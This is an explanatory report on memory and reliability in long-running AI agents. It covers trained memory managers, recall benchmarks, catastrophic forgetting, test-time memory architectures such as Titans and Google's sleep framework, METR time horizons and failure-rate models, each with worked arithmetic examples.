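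Memory-R1, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains two models, a memory manager and an answer agent. The manager reads a conversation and compares each new piece of information with similar entries in the memory store. It then adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing. The answer agent receives up to 60 retrieved entries, picks out the useful ones and answers the question. The reward depends on whether the agent's answer exactly matches the correct one. The answer agent stays fixed while the manager trains, so a change in the reward reflects what the manager did to the store.

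One of the two training methods they tried, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same problem and compares them:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

Suppose the manager edits the store in eight different ways, and two of the resulting stores lead to a correct answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training makes the decisions in the two successful attempts more likely (an advantage of 1.73) and those in the other six less likely (an advantage of −0.58).

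In the paper's example, a user mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and later mentions adopting another, called Scout. An untrained manager treats this as a contradiction and deletes the entry about Buddy, while the trained manager updates the entry to include both dogs. Nobody has to label the correct edit for training, because deleting the entry about Buddy leads to wrong answers later.

Memory-R1 needed only 152 training questions, but its main test, LoCoMo, uses short conversations. They average about 16,000 tokens, according to a comparison of benchmarks in *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Memory-R1 also requires questions with known answers soon after the memory decision. A research project rarely provides these, so the training signal for storage decisions would stay as weak as it is for Alex.

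*DeferMem* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to distil the evidence after the question arrives. It is much clearer by then what matters, but the system must have kept the evidence.

### Tests of recall across sessions

LongMemEval-S is the standard test of whether an assistant remembers earlier conversations. It has 500 questions, each with its own history of roughly 40 to 60 sessions. Some questions require the assistant to combine facts from several sessions or are about a fact that has changed. The assistant should decline to answer 30 of the questions because their histories don't contain the answer.

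The best reported scores are close to the maximum of 500. Chanhnourack's system answered 479 and 475 questions correctly in two runs. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6 per cent, which is 478 questions. The developers tested their own systems, and Chanhnourack tuned his on all 500 questions. When he had the same AI judge grade one set of answers again, three verdicts changed, so a lead of one or two questions is not meaningful.

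Developers also calculate scores differently. *Agent Zero Memory* lists a competitor, Mastra, at 94.87 per cent. Chanhnourack points out that this is an average over question types, and that Mastra's own counts add up to 468 out of 500, or 93.6 per cent.

It's hard to tell how much of a score comes from the memory system. *Agent Zero Memory* attributes its scores to the memory system, because eight language models all scored between 92.2 and 95.6 per cent with it. In Chanhnourack's tests, however, the number of correct answers ranged from 93 to 479 when different models read the same retrieved packets. The models also had different tools and extra context, so the choice of model may not explain the whole range.

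BEAM includes much longer conversations. Tavakoli and colleagues generated 100 conversations, from 100,000 to 10 million tokens long, and wrote 2,000 questions about them to test ten abilities. They compared three methods: giving the model as much of the conversation as fits in its context window, retrieving the five best-matching exchanges, and LIGHT, which combines retrieval with recent messages and the scratchpad. Scores range from 0 to 1.

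| Model and length in tokens | Long context | Retrieval | LIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, 100,000 | 0.240 | 0.323 | 0.358 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 1 million | 0.259 | 0.307 | 0.336 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 10 million | 0.104 | 0.249 | 0.266 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 100,000 | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1 million | 0.199 | 0.271 | 0.284 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 10 million | 0.122 | 0.216 | 0.192 |

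Retrieval beats long context in every row. The comparison at 10 million tokens is unfair to long context, because neither model could fit the whole conversation in its context window and the long-context version received only the latest part. Both models are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

All three methods scored close to zero on noticing and resolving contradictions, with a maximum of 0.053. That would be alarming for research, but the grading may explain part of it, because the original judge graded answers without being given the question. Zhou and colleagues corrected this and used a newer model. Their best scores on this ability in the 100,000-token conversations were 54 per cent with unprocessed messages and 56 per cent with a memory system.

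Their overall results favour simple retrieval. The table gives percentages, with the best set-up of each kind.

| Method | LongMemEval-S | BEAM, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 22.2 | 24.4 |
| Search over unprocessed messages | 78.0 | 56.2 |
| Best of six memory systems | 64.0 | 53.9 |

The result in the first row reflects the model used more than long contexts in general. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, and cut each history to its most recent 100,000 tokens. The result reverses with a stronger model. On EverMemBench, whose histories run to about a million tokens, Gemini 3 Flash did best with the whole history in its context. BRIDGE scored 7.1 points lower, and the published memory systems scored 13 to 20 points lower. Asawa and colleagues likewise found that keeping the full history beat dedicated memory systems in a test of learning from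 experience.

If the history fits in the context window and the model is good at reading long texts, it seems best to include all of it. Retrieval then mainly saves money. BRIDGE uses 5,000 to 7,000 tokens per question, while the full history takes a million.

LongMemEval-V2 tests memory systems on histories too long for a model's context window. Its 451 questions are about the quirks of particular websites, and the answers are in records of an AI agent's earlier work on those sites. The small version has 100 records totalling 25 million tokens, and the medium version has about 500 records totalling 115 million. Each memory system collects up to 200,000 tokens of evidence, and the same 9-billion-parameter model answers from that evidence for every system. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the time is for the medium version.

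| Memory system | Small | Medium | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Vector search over records | 42.8 | 38.1 | 0.1 |
| Vector search over records and notes | 51.0 | 45.9 | 0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R, three searchable stores | 58.6 | 57.0 | 26 |
| Codex searching plain files | 69.9 | 68.7 | 186 |
| AgentRunbook-C, Codex with a guide and tools | 74.9 | 70.1 | 140 |

Wu and colleagues designed both AgentRunbook systems. The most accurate approach saved the records as ordinary files and let a coding agent look through them. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the coding agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini and the other systems on the small 9-billion-parameter model. But Codex's accuracy fell by only 1.2 points when the history became more than four times as long, which is encouraging for very long projects.

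At 115 million tokens, the medium version is about a thirtieth of Alex's complete record, and a search of two or three minutes is practical if Alex needs it a few times an hour. But all the questions come from outside, and each one indicates that there is something to look for. On day 110, Alex would have to work out without a prompt that day 3 was worth searching. Recalling a past event on request is also different from getting better at the work because of it, and *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is built around this distinction.

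## Memory in the weights: learning while in use

A scientist who has run a procedure fifty times is usually better at it than a beginner with perfect notes. The nearest equivalent in an AI system is weight memory, which is information the system stores by changing the model's parameters during use.

Weights take up the same space however much the model has learned, so there is no growing cache. Training can also change how a model works, not just what it can recall. A note about running a blank before every sample helps only if the agent finds and applies it, while a model that had learned the habit would run the blank without the note. But teaching a network something new tends to make it worse at what it could already do.

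### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large language models, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

A network with two weights, w and u, can show the problem. Both weights start at zero. In task A the network outputs w + u, and the right answer is 2. In task B it outputs w alone, and the right answer is 3. Training on task A raises both weights equally, to w = 1 and u = 1. Training on task B then raises w to 3 and leaves u at 1, because u has no effect on the output in task B. The network now answers 4 in task A, which is as far from 2 as the 0 it answered before training.

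The two-weight network in the example forgets task A because training on task B doesn't reward it for staying good at task A. It has room for both tasks, since w = 3 and u = −1 gets both right. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google, describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network of limited capacity has to forget to make room. That is probably part of the explanation for large models, but it doesn't explain the example.

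### Protecting old abilities

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the old task into the training on the new one. Gradient descent on both tasks together takes the example network to w = 3 and u = −1. But replay requires keeping or regenerating the old examples. For a large model, a small sample has to represent everything it learned in training, and replay doesn't protect abilities that the sample leaves out.

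Another approach, regularisation, penalises changes to important weights. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* names elastic weight consolidation, a DeepMind method from 2017, as one of the best-known examples. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

loss = loss on task B + λ · Σ F(i)·(θ(i) − θ*(i))²

Here θ(i) is a weight, θ*(i) is its value after task A, F(i) estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, suppose λ·F is 1 for both weights. The loss is then (w − 3)² + (w − 1)² + (u − 1)², which is lowest at w = 2 and u = 1. The network answers 3 in task A and 2 in task B, so each answer is wrong by 1. A stronger penalty would reduce the error on task A but increase the error on task B. Because the penalty applies to each weight separately, training does not reach the better solution, in which a lower u makes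 up for a higher w.

How much a model appears to have forgotten depends on when it is tested. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) reports tests throughout a training run instead of only at the end. The company's researchers used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score better. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 8 percentage points and then returned almost to its starting level. A temporary drop matters less to a developer who releases only the finished model, but a model that learns while in use would be working with reduced accuracy until it recovered. The researchers also propose a penalty that limits how far the weights drift.

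Sparse updates change only a small share of the weights each time. If every update changes a random 1 per cent, the second leaves 99 per cent of the weights changed by the first as they were. After 100 updates following the first, only 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) of those weights remain unchanged. Sparse updates therefore need a good rule for choosing weights that matter to the new material and little to the old.

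An adapter avoids touching the main weights at all. For a matrix of weights W, it adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

output = (W + BA)·x

In the illustrative model, with 64 heads of width 128, W could be 8,192 by 8,192, or 67 million numbers. If the thin side of B and A is 64, together they contain about a million numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. An operator could keep one adapter for each user or project, and removing an adapter would restore the original model exactly.

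The adapter itself can still forget. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated updates often cause catastrophic forgetting even when they are low-rank, as an adapter's are. A separate adapter for every lesson would prevent this, but the system would then face the retrieval problem again, because it would need to choose the right adapter each time.

### Titans: a memory that trains as it reads

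Many researchers look to the brain for a solution. In the usual account, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, and the neocortex learns slowly. AI researchers mostly borrow this division of labour, using a fast part for new material and a slow part for what should last. *Wake-Sleep Consolidated Learning* (2024) added an offline sleep phase and reported that earlier learning then made later tasks easier.

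*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), a paper from Google, describes language models that combine attention over a limited stretch of text with a small second network, the neural memory, whose weights change as the model reads. The rest of the model stays fixed during use. Ordinary training has already set up this fixed part so that the memory learns useful things.

For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, much as attention does. The memory M should return v when it receives k, and the loss measures its error:

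ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this loss, ∇ℓ, gives the direction and size of the change that each weight needs. Behrouz and colleagues call it "surprise", because it is large when the memory's answer is far from the value. The memory then changes as follows:

S(t) = η·S(t−1) − θ·∇ℓ

M(t) = (1 − α)·M(t−1) + S(t)

The step size θ controls how strongly the new token affects the update, η controls how much of the previous change carries over (momentum), and α controls how much of the old content fades (forgetting). The model computes all three from the current token. The model reads the memory by passing in a query and taking the output, without changing any weights.

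Suppose the memory is a single weight, currently 2, which it multiplies by the key. The key is 1 and the value is 5, so the memory returns 2 and the loss is 9. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 5) × 1 = −6. If θ is 0.1, η is 0.5, α is 0.1 and the previous change was 0.2, then

S = 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.7

M = 0.9 × 2 + 0.7 = 2.5

The memory now returns 2.5, and the loss has fallen to 6.25. If the next token has the same key and a value of 2.5, its gradient is zero. Momentum still adds 0.35, and the weight moves to 2.6.

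Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025) write in *Titans + MIRAS* that momentum captures relevant tokens that follow a surprise, even if those tokens aren't surprising themselves. Going by the arithmetic, the effect seems more modest, because momentum carries over the earlier token's gradient. This strengthens the memory of the surprising token but doesn't necessarily store anything about the tokens after it.

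This update is close to the gated delta rule if we remove momentum and use a matrix instead of the network. Linear attention is an even simpler case.

Surprise also gives the memory a rule for selecting what to store, which is probably the hardest of the five tests. In Google's example, a picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report produces a large gradient, so the memory stores it strongly. The memory would presumably do the same with the strange instrument reading on day 3. But it would also strongly store random numbers from a broken sensor, which would stay surprising all day, and it would barely store a routine freezer log that turns out to matter on day 110.

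Corrections can also go wrong because of a shortcut that speeds up training. Titans splits the text into chunks and computes every gradient in a chunk from the memory at the start of that chunk. For example, suppose a memory has one weight, which starts at 0, with θ at 0.5 and no momentum or forgetting, and it must store 3 and then 5 under the key 1. If the memory updates after each token, the weight goes to 3 and then to 5. If both tokens are in a single chunk, both changes are computed from 0 and the weight ends at 8, the same wrong answer that plain addition gives. Smaller steps reduce the problem, and a model can learn to take them.

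### How well Titans works

In the version that did best on long texts, the model takes one segment of text at a time and follows these steps:

1. It uses the segment as a query and retrieves related content from the neural memory.
2. It puts that content in front of the segment, along with a few fixed vectors from training.
3. It runs attention over all of this.
4. It updates the memory with the output, so attention influences what the memory stores.

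Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 to 760 million parameters on 15 or 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, this version averaged 52.5 per cent on tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6 for a transformer and 51.4 for the best competing hybrid, which combined Gated DeltaNet with attention. The differences were much larger when the models had to find one hidden item in 16,000 tokens. The table gives percentages.

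| Model | Pass key | Number | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| TTT | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Titans, neural memory only | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Titans, memory and attention | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |

TTT (test-time training) is an earlier design that also trains a network during use, but without momentum or an adaptive forgetting rate. The comparison leaves out Gated DeltaNet, the strongest purely recurrent competitor on the language tests, so it probably makes Titans look somewhat better than it should.

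Removing or simplifying any one part of the memory lowered its score on a long-context test. The neural memory alone scored 92.7 per cent, compared with 87.1 without momentum, 85.6 without forgetting, and 85.3 with a linear memory in place of the deeper network. Deeper memories were slower to train.

The designers ran all these comparisons themselves, and they hadn't released their code when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), at Sapienza University of Rome, tried to rebuild the model in *Titans Revisited*. The original description left out several details, such as the number of attention heads, so the researchers had to test different possibilities.

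Their results were mixed. The rebuilt Titans correctly predicted 5.51 per cent of hidden words in news articles, compared with 5.58 per cent for a standard transformer and 5.23 per cent for Titans without its memory. In film recommendation, where a perfect score is 1, Titans scored 0.437 with the memory and 0.342 with attention alone, but an established recommendation model scored 0.445. The memory was slightly better than two competitors at forecasting temperatures in electrical transformers, although its error of 0.487 was larger than the 0.420 in the original paper.

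Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly lowered it. They suggest that the frozen part may keep producing keys and values that no longer suit the changed memory.

The experiments support the claim that the memory adds something to short-range attention. They provide little evidence about very long texts, because the sequences had at most 512 tokens. The frozen-model test still gives reason to doubt that this kind of memory will accumulate skill over months.

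### ATLAS and Hope: longer views

The Titans memory learns from one token at a time, which invites the same trouble as training on task A and then on task B. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, changed the loss so that it covers a window of recent tokens:

ℓ = Σ γ(i)·‖M(φ(k(i))) − v(i)‖²

The weight γ(i) lets the model ignore irrelevant tokens in the window. If both tasks from the two-weight example fell inside one window, the update would move the weights toward w = 3 and u = −1, which is in effect replay over a short distance.

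The function φ expands each key by taking products of its numbers. A key with 128 numbers has 8,256 different products of two numbers, so a linear memory could keep up to 8,256 keys separate instead of 128, but its matrix would have to be 64.5 times as wide. ATLAS also replaces plain gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that makes better use of the loss's curvature.

Its designers report that it outperformed transformers and recent recurrent models on language and recall. On BABILong, which tests whether a model can combine facts scattered through a very long text, they report "+80%" at 10 million tokens, which presumably means accuracy above 80 per cent. But the memory is normally cleared between texts, so nothing carries over from one to the next. For this reason they prefer the name "test time memorization" to "test time training".

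*Nested Learning* introduced Hope, a model that adds slower memories to a version of Titans. Hope passes each token through a chain of small networks that update at different intervals. A network with an interval of C tokens adds up its gradients over C tokens, then changes its weights once. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* describes a version with four networks, whose intervals range from 16 tokens to 16 million. Over Alex's 3.6 billion tokens, the fastest network would change 225 million times and the slowest 225 times, or about once every four and a half hours.

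Google's researchers tested Hope with up to 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The Decoder gives approximate results for the largest models. Better models have a lower loss and a higher benchmark average.

| Model | Loss score | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 | 52 |
| Samba, a hybrid with Mamba | 15 | 54 |
| Titans | 14 | 57 |
| Hope | 13 | 58 |

Hope's gain over Titans is small. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's magazine that the results suggest spreading updates over several timescales reduces interference with earlier learning, but don't solve forgetting. Hope's designers later accepted that the model only postpones forgetting, because its slower levels have to fit new knowledge into the same number of weights.

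### Google's sleep framework

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post of 27 October 2026, presents a way of giving those slower levels more room. The underlying paper is *Language Models Need Sleep*, which Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues first made public in September 2025. The model alternates between a waking phase, in which it takes in new material, and a sleep phase, in which it receives little or no outside input. (Anthropic uses the word "dreaming" for something else, a process that corrects a model's written notes, as Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes.)

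Sleep begins when one of the faster levels is due for an update that would overwrite some of its content. The model first moves that content into the next slower level:

1. It computes the faster level's update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It unlocks a small, unused set of weights in the slower level, called an expert.
3. Using distillation, it trains its updated self (the student) to behave like its current self (the teacher), and changes only the new expert's weights.
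4. It applies the update, clears the faster level's temporary experts and switches on the new one.

In the two-weight example, this would be like keeping w and u at 1 and adding a new weight of 2 that is active only in task B. Both answers would then be right, provided the model identifies the task correctly. A component called a router does this.

The student can't consult the original material during sleep, so the teacher generates text for it. Training maximises

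(1 − a)·r − a·D

where D is the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities, r rewards the student for continuing the teacher's text in the same way, and a sets the balance between them. The reward combines a judgement of whether the meaning is the same (1 or 0) with a measure of how many tokens match.

If both parts count equally, a 20-token continuation with the right meaning and three changed tokens scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925. One that loses only a minus sign matches on 19 of 20 tokens, but scores 0.475 if the judge detects the change in meaning. Consolidation could therefore preserve an experimental result exactly, but only if the teacher happens to write about it and the judge detects such errors.

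In the second stage, dreaming, the model writes practice texts about the new material. Its routers also pick experts at random to mix in unrelated knowledge. The model keeps the texts that seem likely to teach it most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of itself on each. If a copy does better on a test, the model becomes more likely to write texts like the one that copy was trained on. Behrouz and colleagues describe this as self-improvement without human supervision, but like Memory-R1, it depends on a test.

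The table shows, as percentages, how well a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model writes its own training material.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |

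Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, which builds on SEAL. Even the best method got more than half the questions wrong, so it is a poor substitute for keeping the passages on disk. Memory in the weights seems better suited to general lessons than to exact readings.

The most direct test of catastrophic forgetting used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from the models' training data. When a model was taught one after the other, ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains, and fine-tuning did even worse on at least one language. With three levels of consolidation, the sleeping model translated almost as well as when it had learned each language separately. The experiment covered only two languages, whereas a six-month project would require the model to retain many successive lessons.

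On BABILong, Hope with sleep stayed accurate up to 10 million tokens, while Titans got much worse beyond about a million. All the small models, including Hope, had trained on the benchmark's own tasks and did much worse without that training. The larger models in the comparison, such as GPT-4, had no such training.

Some of the other gains are small. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, sleep scored 79.2 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 76.6 for the best alternative and 73.8 for the original model. On eight abstract puzzles with five attempts each, sleep succeeded in 32 of the 40 attempts (80 per cent) and SEAL in 29 (72.5 per cent).

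Sleep takes four times as much computation per training step as ordinary fine-tuning. Behrouz and colleagues found that fine-tuning needed about four times as long to reach the same mathematics scores, so sleep may still take less computation for that purpose. The method's own designers made all these comparisons.

Repeated self-training carries its own risk. The paper cites work by Kim and colleagues (2026) in which models that learned from better-informed versions of themselves stopped expressing uncertainty and scored up to 40 per cent lower on unfamiliar mathematics problems. Sleep should reduce this risk by consolidating new knowledge before the model starts to dream. But the slowest level has no slower level to pass its contents to, and the spare experts are limited, so a long enough project would presumably use them up.

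### Running models that change

Copies of a model diverge once they learn from different experiences. Goodhart argued that a continually learning model might treat different users differently, which creates problems of security and consistency. Averaging the copies' weights doesn't reliably combine what they learned. In the two-weight example, a copy that learned only task A has w = 1 and u = 1, and one that learned only task B has w = 3 and u = 0. Each copy does its own task perfectly. Their average, w = 2 and u = 0.5, gives 2.5 in task A and 2 in task B, both wrong.

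Pooling the copies' experience works better than pooling their weights. Copies could send their records to one central model, which trains on all the records and replaces the copies. For a chatbot, this would mix many people's private information into one set of weights. That would be less of a problem for a company like Magma, which owns all of Alex's work. However, one model would have to absorb everything hundreds of copies had learned.

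Goodhart's other objection was that people trust a model because its weights stay the same: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Turing Post likewise calls constant live updating risky. An offline phase partly answers these concerns because the operator can save the old version, test the new one before using it, and go back if something has broken. But a sleep every four and a half hours leaves little time for testing, and tests catch only the failures someone thought to look for.

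Customers may not know that anything has changed. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that if Google used this design in its products, their knowledge would update on a cycle that nobody outside the company could see. Google could publish a version number and test results after each sleep. Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either, because an agent with a file of notes already acts differently when the notes change.

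Personal weights also take longer to run. A company normally serves many users at once with one copy of the weights, which the chip loads once for each round of tokens. Batista and colleagues timed a small Qwen model, whose weights took 6.8 milliseconds to load. With a separate model for each of 100 users, loading would take 680 milliseconds per round. If each user instead had an adapter one sixty-fourth the size of the model, loading the shared weights and all 100 adapters would take about 17 milliseconds.

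Adapters therefore make personal models much cheaper, though still more expensive than a single shared model. The extra cost may hardly matter for a six-month research project, since one changing model can serve the whole project and its operator would probably pay for a dedicated copy.

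## How reliability changes as tasks get longer

An agent with a perfect memory could still fail at a long project, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.999, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting through n steps is 0.999ⁿ, or about 0.37 for 1,000 steps and 0.00005 for 10,000. Half of all runs fail within 693 steps. To have an even chance of finishing the 3.6 million timesteps of Alex's project, the agent would have to average no more than one mistake in about 5.2 million steps.

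Small improvements in accuracy per step let an agent complete much longer tasks. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right has a 50 per cent chance of completing 693 steps without an error. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 6,931 steps.

### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to real agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents on tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The hazard rate is the risk that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed yet. If this rate is a constant λ, the chance of success on a task of length t is

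S(t) = exp(−λt) = 2^(−t/H)

where H = ln 2/λ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the 50% time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p follows by solving S(t) = p:

t = H · log₂(1/p)

For p = 0.8, log₂(1.25) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For 99%, the factor is 0.0145, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds. The model also predicts that each time the half-life doubles, the success rate on a given task rises to its square root, for example from 50% to 71% and then to 84%.

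Ord called the evidence "merely suggestive", and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, fits the model badly. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. Under the model, its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 failed surprisingly often on short tasks, given that it could do some very long ones.

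Later analyses used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is less than 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites Hamilton's analysis, which found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans. On this curve the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/κ) of the 50% horizon, so the ratio for Opus 4.5 corresponds to a κ of about 0.48. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and wrote that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

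### Recovery and unequal tasks

Recovery from errors lowers the hazard but doesn't by itself make it fall over time. If an agent with 99.9 per cent accuracy repairs nine mistakes in ten, one step in 10,000 is fatal, and that rate stays constant throughout the task. For the hazard to fall, the agent has to get better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as it works, perhaps because it has become familiar with the code. The hazard could also rise, because a mistake is harder to undo once later work depends on it, as with Alex's contaminated sample.

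Differences between tasks can produce the same curve even when the hazard within each task is constant. If the agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, its overall success rate falls to 80 per cent at about 40 minutes and to 50 per cent at about three hours, a ratio of 0.22. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the easier half.

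*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that comparing results across many tasks can't separate these explanations, and proposes running the same task repeatedly. If agents become less likely to fail as they work, most of the risk in a six-month project is near the start, but if only the tasks differ, a hard project is as risky in its fifth month as in its first week.

### METR's time horizons

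METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks. Experts do the tasks first, to establish how long each one takes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the rest of the procedure: most models attempt each task about eight times, and METR then fits a logistic curve to the results,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · log₂(t/h)))

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length.

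In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
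| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from the January table. In March, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May.

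METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row is a lower bound. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.5, whose 95 per cent confidence interval on the older tasks ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In June, METR also said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

In the January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Alex's project takes 1,000 working hours, about six doublings above 16 hours. At four months per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach 1,000 hours in about two years, but a model with that horizon would still fail half the time on projects of that length.

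Very high reliability is harder to predict. Fitting the logistic curve to the two older values for Opus 4.5 gives a β of about 0.41 and a 99% horizon of roughly seven seconds. Assuming a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon gives about four minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and they differ by a factor of more than 35.

Time horizons are also weak evidence about memory. A task may take a person many hours because they have to learn things that the model already knows. Each task starts fresh, so success never depends on remembering an earlier one. Even a 16-hour task might fit into one context window, since a million-token window allows 62,500 tokens per hour of human work. Time horizons can therefore rise because models write better code, even if their memory doesn't improve.

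### When mistakes stay in the record

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested execution separately from planning. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn, the prompt named the words to look up, and the model only had to add their numbers to a running total. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

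Accuracy per step fell as the runs went on, and long context was only part of the reason. Models also made more mistakes when the history contained their own earlier mistakes. For example, if a first mistake raises the error rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the next 1,000 steps will contain about ten errors instead of one. Making the models larger didn't eliminate this effect, but letting them reason before answering reduced it.

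A complete record can therefore do harm when it contains unnoticed mistakes. The robot with the chopstick benefited from remembering its failed grip because it had detected the failure.

Simulated businesses test longer and less tidy work. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a vending machine, and every model failed in some runs. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others went into strange loops from which they rarely recovered. The failures did not clearly correlate with when the context window filled up, which suggests that running out of space was not the main cause.

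AhaBench (Cheng and colleagues) includes a similar business that runs for a simulated year. An agent orders stock, sets prices and collects cash while dealing with refunds, phishing, broken machines and late deliveries. A run ends early if the business has lost $500 or goes 20 days without a successful order. The table shows some results over five runs per model.

| Model | Mean profit | 95% interval | Full years completed |
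|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | $2,884 | $2,436 to $3,332 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,834 | $824 to $4,844 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,433 | $1,484 to $3,383 | 5 of 5 |
| Hy3 Preview | $1,555 | $670 to $2,441 | 1 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $747 | −$287 to $1,782 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | $338 | −$48 to $724 | 5 of 5 |

Hy3 Preview made more money than GPT-5.4 but stopped ordering stock in four of its five runs. Final profit can also hide earlier losses. In a version without incidents, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended the year $495 ahead, but its running profit averaged −$10 because it recovered late.

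The agents had very little memory, since each decision was a new request containing only the instructions, the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent changes. Three models still ran the business profitably for a year, because the stock levels and bank balance gave them most of the information they needed. Having so little memory is a bigger problem in research, because the current state of a laboratory doesn't show why someone rejected a hypothesis months earlier.

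### Are long failures consistent or random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail the same way each time. They ran a model repeatedly on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias² of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

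The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This could be because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same.

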